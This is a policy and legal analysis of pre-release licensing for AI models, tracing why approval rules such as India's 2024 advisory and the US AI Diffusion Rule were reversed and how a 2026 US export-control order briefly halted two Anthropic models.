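# Licensing AI models before release: why approval rules get reversed and what makes them last

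## What approval rules are and how they are undone

Under pre-deployment approval, or licensing, a product may not be released until a public authority approves it. Governments have long applied this rule to medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear power plants. Since 2024 a few have also tried it on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly aiming at frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Supporters worry that such a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen, and that a model is hard to recall once copies are out. Others think AI should not need a licence.

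Governments sometimes drop these requirements soon after imposing them. In March 2024, India's IT ministry told companies to get permission before offering untested AI models, then withdrew the requirement two weeks later. US drug approval, by contrast, has lasted since 1938. The difference comes partly from choices the drafter can make, such as the scheme's legal form, the products it covers, the safety standard and the number of examiners, and partly from politics, which the drafter mostly can't control.

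### Who waits for whom

A government can put itself between a finished product and its release in several ways, and they differ mainly in who has to wait.

Notification is the lightest type of rule. The developer tells the authority what it is about to do and can then go ahead without waiting for a reply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 placed roughly this kind of reporting duty on developers who trained a model above a compute threshold, meaning a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. No model at the time was large enough to trigger the duty, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI along the lines of US aircraft certification.

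Under a filing system, the developer registers the product and submits documents about it. This can amount to notification with more paperwork. But it is in effect an approval rule if the developer may not launch without a registration and the authority can refuse the application or block the launch by not answering.

Under technical review, the government examines a product once, and the seller then needs no licence for each sale. The United States adopted this system for most commercial encryption exports in January 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that a company could ship reviewed encryption products of any strength to private customers in all but seven countries, which Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism. Exporters still had to wait 30 days after submitting a product. In October 2000 the government generally dropped that wait for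 exports to 23 countries, including most of Western Europe. Exporters to those countries still filed much the same paperwork, but without the wait, the review was close to a notification requirement.

Bank regulators use a variant called the supervisory non-objection, a written statement that the regulator does not object to a planned activity. The regulator never formally approves the activity, but the bank must have the statement before it starts, just as other applicants must have approval. If the regulator does not reply, the bank cannot proceed.

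Full approval is the strictest kind of rule. *Certified Safe* defines it as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without explicit approval based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. For a new aircraft, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) work out ground and flight tests on prototypes. The manufacturer may build and sell the design once the agency has verified the results.

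Even here, what happens when the agency doesn't respond depends on how the law is written. In 1938 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to turn down an unsafe drug, and if the agency missed the deadline, the drug could go on sale. Lawyers call this deemed approval. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress lengthened the period to 180 days, required evidence that a drug works, and ended deemed approval. When an agency is slow or understaffed, a deemed-approval clause exposes the public to unexamined products, while leaving the clause out makes applicants and the people who would have used their products wait.

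Export licences govern transfers abroad or to foreigners rather than release itself, but for a model sold over the internet they can in effect control release. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after they went on the market. This was strictly a recall, but it belongs with the approval cases because the models' return depended on the government's consent.

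### Forms of reversal

A reversal is any step that takes an approval rule out of operation or removes most of its substance. It can take six forms:

- Withdrawal, where the issuing authority takes the requirement back. India's ministry issued a new advisory on 15 March 2024 that superseded the one of 1 March and no longer asked for "explicit permission", as AZB & Partners reported in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024).
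- Repeal, where the government formally deletes the rule. The US Commerce Department removed most of its AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- Non-enforcement, where the rule stays on the books and officials ignore it. Commerce had done this to the same rule in May 2025, in a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
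- Postponement. In November 2025 Commerce suspended for a year a rule extending export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, and it has since pushed the date to 10 January 2027, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
- Annulment by a court. In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that struck down encryption export rules as a prior restraint, meaning a permission requirement imposed before speech takes place. The court later agreed to rehear the case.
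- Substantial narrowing, as with the encryption rules of January 2000.

One rule can go through more than one of these. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models (the numerical parameters that a model consists of). It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, found that a year later the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had not taken the procedural steps needed to rescind it. Formal repeal took another six months. The repeal document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*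 (2026), states that the agency never enforced the rule.

Non-enforcement appeals to a government in a hurry because a press release takes only a day. Officials can also start enforcing the rule again without writing anything new, which leaves companies uncertain. Morrison Foerster describes a long period when it was unclear whether parts of the Diffusion Rule that had codified older guidance still applied.

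### What stays behind

Reversing an approval rule rarely returns an industry to where it was before. Some duty or practice usually stays in force, and this remnant can matter more to a developer than the rule that was reversed.

India dropped its permission requirement after two weeks, but the replacement advisory kept a duty on platforms to mark AI-generated content with labels, metadata or identifiers (JSA, *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*). That advisory was still in force in November 2024, when Mohanty and Sahu surveyed the field in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024). Companies were therefore still bound by a labelling rule after India had abandoned AI licensing.

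More controls survived the reversal of the Diffusion Rule. A separate requirement from November 2023 stayed fully in force throughout the enforcement pause. Under it, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that Commerce had to issue guidance in May 2026 to remind exporters of this requirement. The repeal deleted the control on model weights, which was the only part of the rule that dealt with AI models themselves. The hardware controls survived in altered form, and the repeal kept their worldwide reach and one of the rule's licence exceptions (standing permissions that replace individual licences when stated conditions are met).

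A remnant need not be written down. When the US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the company promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give officials expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so they can test it before broad release. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

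In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, published an article titled *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Whether or not that label is right, developers now have good reason to ask the administration before releasing a model. An informal veto may well be worse for a developer than the licence it replaced, because it has no deadline or published standard and leaves little for a court to review.

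### The cases

The table lists the eight cases that later sections draw on, four of which are new or have been mentioned only in passing. India's drone rules of 2021 required many permissions to make, own or fly a drone. In the bank case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, required them to get its non-objection before starting certain cryptocurrency business. The BitLicense is New York State's licence for companies that deal in virtual currency. Drug approval is the FDA system described above.

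| Rule | Imposed | Reversed | Days elapsed | Form of reversal | Remnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's AI advisory | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 | 14 | Withdrawal and replacement | Labels and metadata on AI-generated content |
| US controls on two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 | Withdrawal | Early government access and testing |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | 13 May 2025; repealed 19 November 2026 | 120; 675 to repeal | Non-enforcement, then repeal | Older chip licences, one licence exception, worldwide reach of chip controls |
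| India's drone rules | March 2021 | August 2021 | About 165 | Repeal and replacement | Registration, type certification, permission in restricted airspace |
| US bank-crypto non-objection | November 2021 | March 2025 | About 1,200 | Withdrawal | Ordinary bank supervision |
| US encryption export licences | Cold War | 14 January 2000, after easing from 1996 | Decades | Narrowing in stages | One-time technical review, reporting, licences for some buyers |
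| New York's BitLicense | June 2015 | Still standing | More than 11 years | None | Not applicable |
| US drug approval | 1938 | Still standing | 88 years | None | Not applicable |

Each duration runs from the day a rule took effect to the first official act that ended it in practice. Figures given only in months are rounded. The Anthropic dates are the firmest, because the company's account matches Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* and the 18 days reported in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). But the government had already let selected US organisations use the more powerful of the two models again on 26 June, after 14 days. Choosing different dates would change other rows much more. The Diffusion Rule, for example, ended before its compliance date, so counting from that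 date would give a negative duration.

### Why governments reverse

Three pressures are the usual suspects: industry opposition, limited administrative capacity and legal challenge. They leave different traces.

If industry opposition caused a reversal, complaints should come first and the reversal should give the complainers what they asked for. Both are true of India's advisory. Mohanty and Sahu say the government withdrew it after sharp criticism, while AZB & Partners write more cautiously that industry concerns were "presumably" the reason. Companies and allied governments both protested the Diffusion Rule, and Commerce gave both the burden on firms and the damage to diplomatic relations as reasons for dropping it, so it is hard to say how much the companies' objections mattered.

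If limited capacity led to a reversal, there should have been queues and missed deadlines first. This almost rules out capacity as the cause of the fastest reversals. India reversed its rule after 14 days, and the Diffusion Rule was reversed before anyone had to comply with it, so no backlog can have built up in either case, although officials may have expected one. Capacity is a more plausible explanation where a scheme ran long enough to process applications.

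The sign of a legal challenge is a lawsuit or a credible threat of one. The clearest record comes from encryption, where the Congressional Research Service found that judges ruled both ways, depending largely on whether they saw the code as expression or as a working device. Anthropic complied with the June directive but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should block releases only through a transparent statutory process.

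A fourth explanation is that the rule was a mistake and the government corrected it. This deserves more weight than advocates of licensing tend to give it, but it is hard to test because everyone who wants a rule gone calls it a mistake. The Commerce Department called the Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in 2025, but a new administration can easily say that about its predecessor's work. When the department repealed the rule in November 2026, the same document added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which shows that the department did not object to licensing chips in itself.

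The eight cases in the table can't show how often approval rules fail, because six were chosen because governments reversed them and two because they lasted. Calculating a failure rate would require a list of every approval rule adopted over some period, including those that got little attention. Comparing the short-lived rules with the long-lived ones can suggest reasons for the difference but can't prove any, because the cases differ in too many ways at once. US drug approval, for example, has a statute behind it, but it also followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a single untested medicine.

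How long an approval rule lasts does not show how well it works. India's advisory lasted two weeks, which Nachiappan (2024) sees as a sign of agility in *India's Nimble AI Approach*. If the permission requirement was a bad idea, dropping it after two weeks was better than keeping it for two years. The original drug law stood for 24 years before Congress required companies to show that a new drug worked.

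## Choosing the legal instrument: advisory, guidance, regulation or statute

Officials who want companies to seek permission before releasing a model can put the requirement in an advisory, a guidance letter, a regulation or a statute. The choice may matter little to a company that intends to comply, but it affects how hard the requirement is to remove later, because removing a rule usually takes the same steps as making it.

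### What each instrument takes to make and unmake

Advisories and guidance are the easiest instruments to issue. An official writes a text explaining how the agency interprets existing law, a superior approves it, and the agency publishes it. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts such documents from the public comment it requires for binding rules. The Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency that did not need public comment to issue an interpretation does not need it to change or repeal one either. Guidance in theory creates no new duties, but a company that depends on the agency's goodwill will often treat it as binding, so the agency gets much of the effect of a rule without going through the process of making one.

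Executive orders are quick to issue but also easy to undo, since a successor can revoke one on any day. An order instructs federal agencies, so to reach private companies a president also needs a statute that gives the agencies power over those companies.

To issue a binding regulation, a US agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final text with its reasons. Repeal requires the same process, and courts check the reasons. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court ruled the cancellation unlawful because the agency had not adequately explained it.

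Congress and agencies can get around this protection. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can void a recent regulation with simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, and the agency may not then issue substantially the same rule without a new law. Rules that an outgoing administration finishes in its last months are the most exposed. An agency can also stop enforcing a rule, as the Commerce Department did with the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had skipped the usual comment period before taking effect, because US export-control law exempts such rules from that requirement.

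Passing a statute requires a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Repealing it requires the same, and its supporters get several chances to block repeal.

### India's advisory of March 2024

India imposed its permission requirement in a two-page letter. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent it on 1 March 2024, signed by the official who coordinated its cyber-law group. A general election was weeks away, and a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had just accused Google of breaking Indian law over its Gemini chatbot's answer to a user who asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

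MeitY's letter, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), covered "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, including large language models, as well as software and algorithms. Offering any of these to users on the "Indian Internet" required the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and a label warning that the output might be wrong. Companies whose tools could produce deepfakes or misinformation were to mark the output with a permanent label or identifier. All of them were to comply immediately and report their actions to the ministry within 15 days. The letter did not name an office to apply to, a test to pass or a deadline for the government's answer.

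The advisory's heading cited the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the 2021 rules on intermediaries, which are companies that host or carry other people's content. But Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, found no reference in the text to a power to require prior approval, and pointed out that advisories in India have no statutory force and only inform the public about existing law. The 2021 rules also faced 17 petitions in Indian courts. Sinha noted that no Indian law defined "undertested" or "unreliable" AI, the key terms in the permission clause, and that they had no settled scientific meaning. Since every large language model makes mistakes, a literal reader could have applied the clause to all of them.

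Start-ups protested that only large companies could afford testing and government approval. On 4 March Chandrasekhar replied on the social network X that permission was "only for large platforms" and that the advisory would not apply to start-ups, although the letter was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms". According to The Wire (2024), the senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, then exempted health care and agriculture at a press conference and described the document as an advisory to test models before launch, not a "regulatory framework".

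These clarifications made things harder to follow. Neither the Act nor the rules defined "platform", so it was unclear which companies counted as "large" or "significant" platforms. Chandrasekhar also called the permission process an "insurance policy" for companies that consumers might otherwise sue. Sinha asked what law let the ministry offer such protection and why, if it was worth having, start-ups could not have it too. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, questioned whether a minister's posts on a personal account had any legal effect.

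The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, just as the companies' reports were falling due. The new text dropped both the permission requirement and the report. Companies could offer an unreliable model as long as they told users that its output might be unreliable. Other duties grew, according to JSA, an Indian law firm. Labels now had to make it possible to identify whoever altered synthetic content as well as whoever first made it, and companies had to keep out content that was unlawful under any Indian law, not just the IT Act and its rules. JSA read the new advisory as applying to all intermediaries and platforms, although Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that the ministry at first sent it to only eight large social media companies. The second advisory was no clearer than the first about its legal basis.

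The permission requirement was easy to withdraw because it was only an advisory, so the ministry needed no vote, consultation or published reasons. But the choice of an advisory probably also explains why the requirement existed at all. One official told Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory was the product of another agency's influence and not MeitY's own idea. A proposal with so little support inside the ministry might not have survived the making of a formal rule.

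The history of the labelling duty supports this reading. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reports that on 10 February 2026 the government put mandatory marking of AI-generated content into the binding rules for intermediaries. The government never did the same for the permission requirement. Officials gave the stronger instrument to the duty they still wanted after two years, so binding rules last at least partly because of the support that produced them.

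India may soon blur the distinction between advisories and binding rules. In March 2026 MeitY proposed a rule obliging intermediaries to follow its written advisories and directions. A company that refused would risk losing its safe harbour, the legal immunity for what its users post. ThePrint explains that companies could previously contest an advisory or delay acting on it without any defined penalty. The draft would also make the ministry state the legal basis of each direction, which it failed to do in March 2024. In August an official told Hindustan Times (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026) that the ministry might bring this part into force separately. The rule would give companies more reason to obey, but it would not make the instructions more likely to last, because the ministry could issue and cancel them as quickly as advisories.

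### The bank letters

US bank regulators maintained a permission requirement for more than three years with instruments hardly more formal than India's. Under the first Trump administration, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued three letters confirming that national banks could hold cryptocurrency for customers and conduct some related business. In November 2021, under President Biden, the OCC added a condition. A bank had to notify its supervisory office in writing and should not start these activities until it received a written non-objection, according to the law firm Fenwick's *OCC Reaffirms Bank Authority to Engage in Cryptocurrency Activities*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve, which supervise most state-chartered banks, followed with letters of their own.

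| Agency | Letter | Issued | What a bank had to do | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | Interpretive Letter 1179 | 18 November 2021 | Give notice and wait for written non-objection | 7 March 2025, by Interpretive Letter 1183 |
| FDIC | FIL-16-2022 | 7 April 2022 | Notify the agency and supply information on request | 28 March 2025, by FIL-7-2025 |
| Federal Reserve | SR 22-6 | 16 August 2022 | Notify the Fed before starting | 24 April 2025 |
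| Federal Reserve | SR 23-8 | 8 August 2023 | Wait for written non-objection before dealing in dollar tokens (stablecoins) | 24 April 2025 |

On paper, two of the four letters required only notice, but banks did not always experience them that way. In February 2025 Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman and a critic of the earlier policy, said that banks that came forward had met repeated requests for information, months of silence and instructions to pause. *Federal Reserve Withdraws Crypto-Asset Guidance* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, described both Federal Reserve letters as requiring prior approval.

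Banks followed these letters even though none was a regulation. A bank's supervisor examines it regularly, rates its management and decides on its other applications, so few banks would start a business after their examiner had told them to wait. MeitY had no comparable power over a company launching a chatbot. Supervisors' power over banks is probably a large part of why the letters lasted three years, although support within the Biden administration must have helped.

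The three agencies' requirements for banks' crypto activities ended within seven weeks of each other after the government changed. The OCC withdrew its requirement in a new interpretive letter and, on the same day, withdrew from two joint statements of 2023 in which the agencies had warned banks about crypto risks, according to OCC's *Bank Activities* (2025). The FDIC followed three weeks later. On 1 April French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to the Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, urging the Fed to rescind both of its letters. The Fed did so 23 days later, which Long, Naib and Behar (2025), in *FRB Rescinds Previous Guidance Regarding Crypto Activities in the Banking Sector*, interpret as a response to Hill's request. Powell had also been chairman when the Fed issued the letters, so the reversal did not require a new head of the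 agency.

The Federal Reserve Board (2025) cited evolving risks and support for innovation as its reasons for withdrawing its crypto-asset guidance. It did not have to defend those reasons against public comments, and a future board that disagrees can send a new letter. By then, OCC policy had gone from permissive to restrictive and back in less than five years without a formal rulemaking. Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Withdraw Crypto-Asset Guidance for Banks* advised banks to consider asking their regulators for informal feedback even though they no longer needed approval, apparently because policy could change again.

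### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), contained the reporting duty for very large models and was much better drafted than India's advisory. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples of such tasks included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

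The order was carefully drafted, but it lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, along with dozens of other Biden measures. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have turned the reporting duty into a requirement for quarterly reports, but had not finalized it. If it had, revoking the order would not have been enough to remove the requirement. The new administration would have had to repeal the regulation formally or leave it on the books unenforced.

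The AI Safety Institute, a testing unit in the Commerce Department that came out of the same policy, outlasted the order. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which still tests models under agreements with the companies that make them.

### Drone registration before and after Congress stepped in

These cases all involve different rules in different places. American drone registration is closer to an experiment, because the same rule was struck down and then restored on a different legal basis.

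In December 2015 the FAA ordered hobbyists to register before flying a drone outdoors. The rule covered aircraft weighing 0.55 to 55 pounds (250 grams to 25 kilograms). Owners gave their details online, paid $5 and marked their aircraft with a number. Nobody examined the drone, so this was a filing duty rather than an approval rule. With Christmas sales approaching, the agency skipped the usual comment period.

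Three years earlier, however, Congress had forbidden the FAA to make "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". John Taylor, a hobbyist who represented himself, took the agency to court. The FAA argued that it had not made a new rule, because the law had always required owners to register aircraft and the agency had merely stopped exempting models. Chandrasekhar had similarly defended India's advisory, saying it only reminded companies of liabilities they already had. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the FAA's argument in *Taylor v. Huerta*, decided on 19 May 2017. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," wrote Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court. The court struck down the rule as it applied to model aircraft.

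Congress restored the rule with a single sentence in the annual defence bill, which President Trump signed on 12 December 2017. The break had lasted 207 days. Registration has since remained in force for nearly nine years, through two changes of administration.

The weight limits, the fee and the agency were the same before and after, so the change in legal authority explains why the rule could stand in 2018 but not in 2017. This is strong evidence that clear authority from Congress protects a rule against a lawsuit, but much weaker evidence that rules should be statutes, because the rule Congress restored was still an FAA regulation. It had failed because it broke a specific statutory ban, which most regulations do not do. A regulation with ordinary authority might have lasted just as well.

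The case also provides almost no evidence about whether a rule can withstand political pressure. Registration takes a hobbyist a few minutes, requires a small fee and delays no product launch, so no administration since 2017 has had much reason to attack it. A licence that could keep a company's main product off the market for months would attract much richer opponents than John Taylor, and they would lobby as well as sue.

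### Licensing AI under an old law

An agency could license AI models without a new law from Congress only by relying on a statute written for something else. Two recent lines of Supreme Court decisions have made this harder.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set standards for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency read that phrase as covering a shift of electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court found that a general phrase in an old law was not enough to confer a power that could restructure the national energy market.

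*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even when they would have read it differently. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may give weight to the agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. An agency that newly claimed the power to license AI under a decades-old law would have difficulty showing consistency.

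*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the litigation risks of an approval scheme for AI, concludes that no existing agency could run one without new legislation. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that such a scheme would raise a major question, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. That is a little too confident. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers but allowed a vaccine mandate for health workers on the same day, because the mandate fitted much better with what Congress had told the agency responsible to do. An agency that already approves a type of product could probably require approval of the AI inside it, as the Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices. General-purpose models are harder, because no agency has a specific mandate to approve them.

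The obvious legal bases for a licensing rule look weak. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, can write voluntary standards but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden's order used for the reporting duty, was meant to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher explain that it lets the president put government orders ahead of private contracts, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials and collect information from industry. On a generous reading, the government could use it to make cloud providers serve vetted customers first or report large training runs. None of these powers lets the government stop a company from releasing a model. Biden's order therefore went about as far as its legal basis plausibly allowed, and critics thought it went too far.

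Export-control law is different because it expressly provides for licences, which may be why the government used it in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. But Congress wrote it to govern transfers to foreigners, so a scheme for releases inside the United States would stretch the law beyond that purpose.

A new statute could settle most of these doubts. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so expressly. The statute would have to state that the agency may refuse permission to release a model. Mark and Scher argue that it should be especially explicit about powers such as blocking the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No statute, however, could prevent a company from objecting on free-speech grounds.

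### Statutes fall too

Sceptics can reply that legislatures also change their minds, and the drone case supports them. Congress imposed the ban on model-aircraft rules by statute, created an exception to it less than six years later, and repealed it in 2018.

Licensing laws have also been reversed. From 1938, an American airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board before it could fly a new interstate route. Congress ended that system on its merits 40 years later, in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, after economists and a Senate inquiry had argued that it kept fares high.

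Legislatures can also delay a law before it takes effect. Colorado passed an act on high-risk AI systems in May 2024, with duties starting in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature moved the date to the end of June 2026. A president can also decline to enforce a statute. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he then extended the pause several times.

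So a statute does not guarantee that anyone will apply the rule, but it changes who can permanently remove the duty. TikTok and the companies that served it stayed exposed to a law that a later government could enforce, whereas banks no longer had any duty to follow Interpretive Letter 1179 after March 2025. Comparing how long statutes and other instruments last won't show how much this difference matters, because legislatures tend to pass a law only when support for it is already broad, and that support would help any instrument last.

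The Colorado postponement and the Diffusion Rule suggest that a requirement is especially vulnerable between its adoption and the day it takes effect. By then its opponents have organised, but no company has spent money on complying and no office has a record to defend. Two cases are limited evidence, but they are a reason to keep this period short, perhaps by applying the requirement first to the few developers that already test their models with the government.

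The more serious argument against statutes for AI is that they are slow. Mark and Scher, who favour approval rules, worry that even ordinary rulemaking is too slow for the technology, and a law that contains technical details can be out of date before the agency has hired its staff. A drafter can reduce this problem by dividing the rules between statute, regulations and guidance. The duty to obtain approval, the power to refuse it and the right to appeal belong in the statute, because courts will look for them and a new administration will want to drop them. Test methods and numerical thresholds can go into regulations, which the agency can update under a deadline set by Congress. Guidance would then only explain the regulations, so little is lost if the next officials withdraw it.

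## Deciding case by case: the United States in 2026

The United States had no licensing statute for AI models in 2026. When officials decided that a new model was dangerous, they dealt directly with the company that made it, through a voluntary programme, private letters and many phone calls. The government's informal influence over releases has outlasted the only formal licence requirement, which lasted 18 days.

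### The May draft and the June order

The process began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company feared that hackers would misuse it, so it gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Trump administration, which had revoked President Biden's AI order, began drafting its own.

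Under the draft executive order, developers could volunteer to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before giving them to other trusted partners, according to PPC Land (2026). President Trump was due to sign the seven-page order on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reported that he had just spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI czar until March. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. But the industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026).

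Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico considered a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The 30 days come before a model goes to trusted partners, not before it goes on general sale. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers and officials then choose together which partners get early access. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define a covered model or provide new money.

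The order also kept the draft's disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Sacks had wanted the order to avoid licensing because he believed licensing would let the biggest AI companies capture their regulator.

This clause protected developers less than it seemed to. It meant that the order itself created no power to license models, but agencies kept every power they had under other laws, which a later section expressly preserved. Companies also could not enforce the order in court. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under export-control law. The Center for American Progress called the government's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order, and they certainly contradicted its spirit, though probably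 not its wording.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 blocked most hacking-related requests and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Officials had told the company that this release would be the first test case for the new order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But the review programme did not exist yet, and the agencies had almost eight weeks left to design it.

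Within three days the government learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the two sides disagree about what followed. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that the government had pleaded with the company for hours and turned to export controls only when that failed. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix a problem.

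Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It was an is-informed letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence for named items. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the flaw that worried him.

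The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not screen users by nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide that evening. AP (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for particular exports when it sees an unacceptable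 risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Is-informed letters are fairly routine in the chip trade. The department sends them to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers, often before it writes a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreigner in every country, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds that way.

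There was also some doubt about whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A company that exports software usually sends the buyer a copy, but someone who uses Fable 5 from Toronto sends requests to Anthropic's servers and receives only the answers. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that this kind of remote use is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

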